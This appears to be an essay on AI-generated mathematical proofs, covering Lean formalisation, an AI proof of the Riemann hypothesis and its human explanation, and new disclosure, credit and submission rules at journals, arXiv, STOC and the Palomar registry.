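Thomas Hales does not share Thurston's priorities. He writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. The ideas in his proof were intelligible, but the proof was so hard to check that understanding them did not make people certain it was correct. He therefore led a project to formalise it, which took about 20 years of human labour and produced about 500,000 lines of code.

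People can also use a theorem without understanding its proof. The Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a number is prime by trying randomly chosen numbers, can mistake a composite number for a prime. Gary Miller showed in the 1970s that the test can avoid this error without random choices if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Eric Bach later showed that, to test a number n, trying every number up to 2(ln n)² is enough. For a 100-digit n, that is at most about 106,000 numbers. Alpöge's Lean code proves the version of the hypothesis that this requires, so passing all of those trials now proves that n is prime. The practical gain is small, because faster ways to prove that a number is prime already existed. But many other published theorems also assume the hypothesis, and they now hold without that assumption.

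Knowing the answer may also help people find a better proof. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of *The fall of the theorem economy* points out that even learning that a statement is provable can be the clue someone needs. If mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was provable, for example, they would no longer have to divide their time between trying to prove it and looking for a counterexample.

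In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues more broadly that mathematics should advance public knowledge, and that giving researchers a rewarding experience is not a good enough reason to keep AI away from a problem. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers refusing a cure that AI could find in weeks because they valued the process of running experiments. He also compares his opponents to a coachman who, threatened by the first cars, insists that the point of travel is to enjoy the scenery.

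Juhász wrote this as an argument against banning AI from certain problems, and it is a strong one. It is much weaker as an argument that nobody needs to understand the proofs. A cure works even if no one knows why, but few people outside mathematics were waiting for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and according to Tao, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem has little direct use. Most of the benefit of solving such problems has to come from the ideas. Juhász seems to agree, since he bases his case on models producing "a checkable, human-readable proof" whose techniques people can study and generalise.

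### Explaining the Riemann proof afterwards

In April 2026 Bessis imagined an AI company spending billions of dollars to produce a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year. He didn't expect this exact scenario, but asked what mathematicians would say if it happened. The real proof arrived seven months later and was more than eight times as long, and some mathematicians responded by trying to explain it.

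Software can give a rough description of the proof. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tony Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, used automatic analysis of the text and Lean code to assign the proof's steps to different fields of mathematics. He then measured how many fields the steps were spread over and how often a step in one field relied on a step in another. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and adds that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. Counting fields can't show whether the proof contains a new idea, because a new idea may use only familiar tools. Alpöge, for one, expected the long chain of theta lifts to astonish his colleagues.

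Rubinstein has tried to explain the argument. He posted a 164-page draft the day after Alpöge's announcement and a 265-page version the day after that. It covers only the Riemann zeta function, not the other functions in the Lean proof. He aims for the style of classical number theory, which many more people can read than can read Lean.

In the draft, the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality and two estimates that Rubinstein proves from published theorems. The inequality limits the size of a certain weighted sum over powers of primes. Roughly speaking, a zero of the zeta function that violated the hypothesis would make sums over primes fluctuate too much, so a strong enough limit on such sums rules it out. A number theorist can follow this part without learning about theta lifts.

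The main inequality is much harder to explain, and the draft does not prove it. Instead, Rubinstein reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which he proves outright. He also works through the simplest case of the construction in full, lists the published results that the Lean code uses and says what he still has to write. The Lean proof is complete, so these gaps don't make the theorem doubtful. They are the parts of the proof that nobody has yet put into a form that number theorists can easily read.

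Rubinstein wrote the draft with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, so models are helping to explain the proof as well as find it. This makes the work much faster, but someone who understands the subject still has to compare the explanation with the code. Tao expected mathematicians to need some time to digest the proof, though he noted that they can at least ask a human author, Alpöge, for help.

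## Disclosure, credit and publication rules

In 2025, Emily Riehl proposed a rule under which mathematicians would wait for a proof to be fully explained before accepting it. Since then, conferences, publishers and arXiv, the server where mathematicians post papers before peer review, have announced rules in response to AI. Most of these do less than Riehl's to establish that a proof is correct.

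### Riehl's proposal

Riehl set out her rule on the last slide of a talk, *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* It applies to original mathematics produced by an AI system. Mathematicians would not consider an artificially generated text to be a proof unless it met two conditions:

- It comes as a text in ordinary language, paired with a formalisation of all the definitions, theorems and proofs.
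- A proof assistant has accepted the formalisation, and expert human referees have vetted both the formalisation and the text.

Alpöge's proof did not meet the first condition when he released it, because it had no text. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof has both a paper and Lean code, but some lemmas in the paper differ from those in the code, so the formalisation doesn't cover everything in the text. Referees would still have to vet both the paper and the code.

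Riehl edits a journal in a field where papers tend to be long, technical and hard to referee. She argued that mathematics has coped with human mistakes because authors are careful about claiming a proof, and because readers eventually catch the errors in a paper if enough people read it. Neither safeguard helps much with a model that can produce any number of convincing texts. She conceded that only a minority of mathematicians favoured formal proof at the time, and that her rule would slow AI's progress in the short term.

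### Which proofs would the rule cover?

In Buzzard's forum thread about the slide, Timothy Chow objected that nobody had defined "AI system". The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has long listed his computer as a co-author, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, and it often generates text to go with its proofs. Chow asked whether those papers would stop counting as proofs until someone formalised them. Alex Meiburg replied that the rule covers only artificially generated text, so a proof that relies on a program like Mathematica could still count, but Chow answered that formulas are text too.

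Chow also worried about a double standard, since nobody requires formal proofs from human authors. Riehl said the higher standard was deliberate, because there is usually more evidence for a human proof than appears on the page. Chow came round to the idea on tactical grounds, reasoning that most mathematicians saw no value in proof assistants but loathed AI-generated proofs, and so might accept proof assistants as a defence against such proofs.

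His objection about the boundary is harder to answer. A rule that applies only to AI-generated proofs needs a definition of them, which is hard to write because many papers now combine steps from a person and a model. Applying the rule to every proof would remove the problem, but it would require formalising all new mathematics.

Jason Rute asked about authors who get a proof from a model and understand it themselves. He thought they should first work out a rigorous proof and understand every detail, but that Lean was too high a bar in many fields. He said that if authors couldn't publish such results, the results might circulate only by word of mouth. Riehl was open to an exception for simple lemmas, though she wondered why anyone wouldn't formalise those.

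Dobriban, for example, could justify his statistics theorem himself, but under a strict reading of Riehl's rule, he would not have a proof. An editor who made an exception for authors like him would need a way to distinguish them from authors who only think they understand.

### The incentive to hide AI use

Chow's other objection was that the rule would reward lying. He thought most people would deny using a model if admitting it meant "months of hard labor" with a proof assistant. Rute had already met a PhD student who got a key idea for his thesis from a language model and didn't want to say so because he feared people would look down on him. No rule penalised the student, so attitudes may need to change as well.

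Terence Tao wanted responsible disclosure of AI use to become normal among mathematicians. He argued that if many of them used AI secretly and some were caught, mathematicians would find it harder to criticise amateurs for mass-producing bad proofs.

Formalisation now takes much less work than it did at the time of that exchange. Chow cited two mathematicians who had struggled for days to prove in Lean a fact so simple that an ordinary paper would state it without proof. A few months later, Mitchell Taylor and his collaborator formalised two whole papers within a month. Riehl's rule would therefore burden an honest author less than it would have in 2025. But it would add to the work of referees, who are already short of time, because they would have to vet the code as well as the text.

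Tao's compromise was to formalise only the most intricate part of a paper, which would leave less code to write and vet. Authors could take the preparatory lemmas as axioms in Lean and justify them by citing earlier papers. Mathematicians already do something similar when they use a computer algebra program for one or two steps. Riehl agreed that partial formalisation made sense in many cases. She wanted authors to take on more of the work that readers now do, since writing had become so easy.

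The compromise works best when the author knows where the risk is. First Proof's referees found that much of the risk in AI-written proofs is in the citations. Lean would accept a misquoted theorem if the author had declared it as an axiom, so someone would still have to look up each lemma declared this way.

### What authors disclose

Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, counted how many authors disclose their use of AI. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) covers all 152 papers in classical analysis and representation theory that appeared on arXiv during one week in September.

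| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| No AI used | 6 | 3.9% |

If all the statements are accurate, between 35% and 91% of the papers used AI for the mathematics, depending on how many of those without a statement did. This is why De Bie wants authors to include a statement even if they used no AI. He emailed every paper's authors, and several of the 33 who had replied promised to add one. The academic publisher Springer has told his journal's editors that it will require a statement for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

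The shortest disclosures name the tool, as when an author thanks a chatbot for useful discussions, but don't show whether the model corrected the grammar or found the main idea. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) recommends describing what the tools did, such as searching for counterexamples or repairing a proof, and normally leaving out the product's name. De Bie asks for both the role and the name, along with the sections or theorems concerned and any funding or early access from an AI company. The name can help a reader who knows that a certain model often misquotes papers, but the role is more useful for deciding which steps to check first.

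*Extremal Chowla sets and their linear analogues* (2026), written with the help of an AI system called Co-Scientist, is a good example of description by role. A table in the appendix lists what the system produced and what the mathematician contributed for each component of the paper. For the central definition, the mathematician chose the object to study. For one group of results about its long-run behaviour, the system suggested directions and the mathematician supplied or substantially repaired the arguments. Authors can also attach such notes to individual lemmas and theorems, identified by number, using *mathAIdisclose*, an add-on from CTAN for the typesetting system LaTeX.

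Publishing the prompts or the whole conversation gives readers the most information and lets them check an author's description of who did what. Tao favoured this, while Chow and Niels Voss objected to publishing everything. Voss also distinguished encouraging openness from having institutions enforce it. Eric Vergo, who published the full record of his Chebyshev project, was more concerned about the companies that develop the models. They decide whether users can see a model's working, and he expected commercial pressure to reduce that access.

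Even a complete record like Vergo's doesn't show that the author understands the proof.

### Does disclosure help referees?

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, helped choose papers for SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) calls the conference's rule on disclosing AI use vague and effectively useless. Authors who broke it were rarely punished, and only a few of the well-meaning authors gave enough detail to be helpful.

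At least 12 of the 42 papers assigned to him were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. Six were obvious, but the other six were harder to detect. Experts gave one of them good scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. Another submission was a test of whether a paper generated by language models could get past human referees. The people who submitted it admitted that they had never read it, and they planned to use the reviews to train their system further.

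Kretschmer concludes that journals and conferences should require detailed disclosures, though he doesn't expect this to solve every problem. His experience supports a clearer rule with penalties, but it also shows the limits of any such rule, because people secretly experimenting on referees have a strong reason to omit the disclosure. Disclosure helps referees most when authors are honest, because it shows which parts of the proof need the closest reading.

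### Grading the AI's contribution

Some researchers want a standard scale, so that the public can tell a minor AI result from a major one. Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one in February 2026, modelled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. It grades two things separately. The AI's share of the work can be secondary to a person's, a collaboration or essentially autonomous. The mathematical significance runs from level 0 to level 4. They graded the results of their agent Aletheia, and placed these in the autonomous category:

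| Level | Significance | Aletheia's autonomous results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Three Erdős problems |
| 1 | Minor novelty | One Erdős problem |
| 2 | Publishable research | A paper on eigenweights |
| 3 | Major advance | None |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | None |

Eigenweights are constants that appear in a formula in arithmetic geometry. Three mathematicians had calculated some of them but didn't know how to find them all. The AI system Aletheia did this without human help, using methods from algebraic combinatorics, a field unfamiliar to the mathematicians. The result counts as autonomous because all of the mathematical content came from the AI, though people posed the question and a person wrote the final paper from Aletheia's output.

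*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) classifies four stages of research separately, from formulating the question to explaining the answer. It also distinguishes the AI's independence from the quality of the checking, since people may have checked an autonomous proof thoroughly, or written a paper without checking every step. The classification isn't meant for assigning credit.

Google DeepMind's scale grades roughly how much the AI did and how important the result is, but it doesn't record who understands the proof. Dobriban's theorem and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would both count as collaborations, at very different levels of significance, but the grades wouldn't show that only Dobriban could vouch for every step.

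The grade for novelty can also change after publication. Aletheia solved one "open" Erdős problem that Feng and colleagues left out because it was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. A wiki that tracks AI's work on the Erdős problems has a separate category for such cases. By the counts in *From Solvers to Research*, people later found comparable work for just under 30% of the results that AI had produced largely by itself, without known literature to build on. The wiki lists about twice as many results with significant human involvement as largely autonomous results with no known comparable work.

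### Who gets the credit?

Feng and colleagues believe that only people should be authors, even when an AI system's contribution would earn a person co-authorship. An author is accountable for the whole paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, which Lean can't check. STOC, one of the two most prestigious conferences in theoretical computer science, also allows only humans as authors, as does ITCS, another conference in the field.

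This determines who is responsible for a paper, but not how much admiration its authors deserve. Guo would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Authors would still get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics.

A rule that bases credit on whether a model could have found the proof would be difficult to apply. A proof that no model could find in 2024 might take a model an hour in 2026, so its author's credit would depend on when the committee met. A committee could test a model on the problem, but the model might have seen the published proof in training.

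People whose work a model draws on may also lose credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on June 2, 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, recommends disclosure and warns that models trained on published mathematics often fail to cite the work they combine. Naming the model does not fix this, so an author still needs to search for the original sources.

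OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute of this kind. Some mathematicians were upset that the company had joined in after hearing rumours of progress by Alpöge and Buckmaster. András Juhász, writing in Proofs and Prompts, points out that mathematicians have always raced and sometimes scooped one another. He wants to separate complaints about competition from questions about who deserves attribution and how people treat ideas shared in confidence. He adds that OpenAI denies that its model was trained on the pair's conversations.

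### Limits on the number of papers

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The last figure led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. Authors may use AI as a tool, but since October 1, 2026, each person can make only two submissions a month, as Gooding (2026) confirms. The limit covers every subject. 闻乐 (2026) reports that rejected papers count towards it, and that an older limit of three active submissions at a time still applies.

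The new limit did not stop the growth. arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). This isn't surprising, since about 20,000 people submitting two papers each could have produced September's total. The limit mainly restrains the most prolific authors, including any who write three good papers in a month, and doesn't affect somebody who submits one worthless AI-generated paper a month. Boboris describes the policy as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

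STOC has limited authors to five papers each for its 2027 conference, and gives its reasons in *Explaining the New Policies*. Its two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each, but submissions to SODA had just risen by 50% and those to ITCS by 66%. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's website lists 1,665. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the limit, but even with it, the 99 members of the programme committee evidently had about twice as much to read.

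### Checking that authors understand their papers

Submissions to STOC 2027 are public and carry their authors' names, partly because the organisers think authors should be willing to stand behind their work. The organisers worried that people would use AI to solve important problems, have their papers accepted, and then be unable to answer basic questions at the conference. Each paper therefore needs a video in which an author explains it.

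In its *Author Video Instructions*, STOC asks for a 20- to 30-minute video on the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties the authors overcame. At least one author must be visible. Authors may use AI to help with the slides and editing but not to give the talk, and they can't use the video to correct an error or fill a gap in the paper. If they don't upload a video, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn.

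This is the most direct test of understanding among the new rules, and Vergo would probably have struggled with it. But an author could memorise a script written by a model. The organisers want speakers who can answer questions, which a recording can't test. A short live interview would be a better test, though arranging 1,665 of them would be a huge job.

Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, which would total between 555 and 830 hours, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its mathematics. This saves them time when authors clearly don't understand their own papers, though it could also keep a paper with a good theorem out of the conference because the speaker was nervous.

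Riehl's rule requires referees to vet the text, but it doesn't require the author to understand any of it. Tao took her demand for a readable text as a way to preserve the understanding people gain by finding proofs themselves, but her rule would do more to keep out incorrect proofs.

Other mathematicians have asked AI companies to take more responsibility for explaining their results. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared a week before OpenAI published its 722 papers and drew on more than 600 survey replies. It restates the traditional expectation that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. It also asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Companies don't have to follow these recommendations.

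### Checking that the proof is correct

STOC's *Call for Papers* requires proofs complete enough to fully verify the main claims. But reviewers can choose how much to read beyond the first twelve pages, so no one is required to verify the full proofs. SODA had a similar rule with a ten-page limit, which is how the paper with the empty proofs got good scores.

Reviewers may use language models if the authors consent, and public submissions make this possible without breaching confidentiality. Both reviewers and authors must say how they used AI, except for minor editing of their own text. For the previous year's conference, STOC's Experimental Program offered authors optional feedback from a tool based on Google's Gemini, partly to find technical mistakes before they submitted. These measures should catch some errors, but models also miss many, and STOC doesn't require a formal proof.

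Palomar, the registry that accepted Dan Abramov's proof of Conway's conjecture, requires disclosures with each submission. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced its opening in August and compared it to a preprint server for Lean proofs. The disclosures go in a file that also describes the result in ordinary language, which people submit with the formal statement and its proof. They can submit AI-generated proofs on the same terms as their own.

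Palomar uses a comparator to confirm that the code proves exactly the formal statement, and a language model to check whether the plain-language description appears to match that statement. The comparator is very reliable, but the model is less so and could give a different result if someone ran the check again. AI checks missed serious faults in Meta's textbook translations, for example. Tao stresses that Palomar is not a peer-reviewed journal, and its checks fall well short of a human referee's judgement of whether a result is accurate, new and interesting.

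A theorem could therefore be in Palomar without any expert having read even its statement, as long as the model approved the description. Asking a few specialists to read the statement, as Abramov did, makes the registration much more convincing.

STOC and Palomar leave different gaps, and authors could fill some of them by submitting to both. They would then have a readable paper, a talk and a checked formal proof. This is close to what Riehl proposed, except that no referee would have to compare the paper with the Lean code. Neither organisation requires both submissions, and the conference rules are still changing. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio are running a community survey until January 4, 2027, on how FOCS, the other leading theory conference, should review papers for its next meeting.
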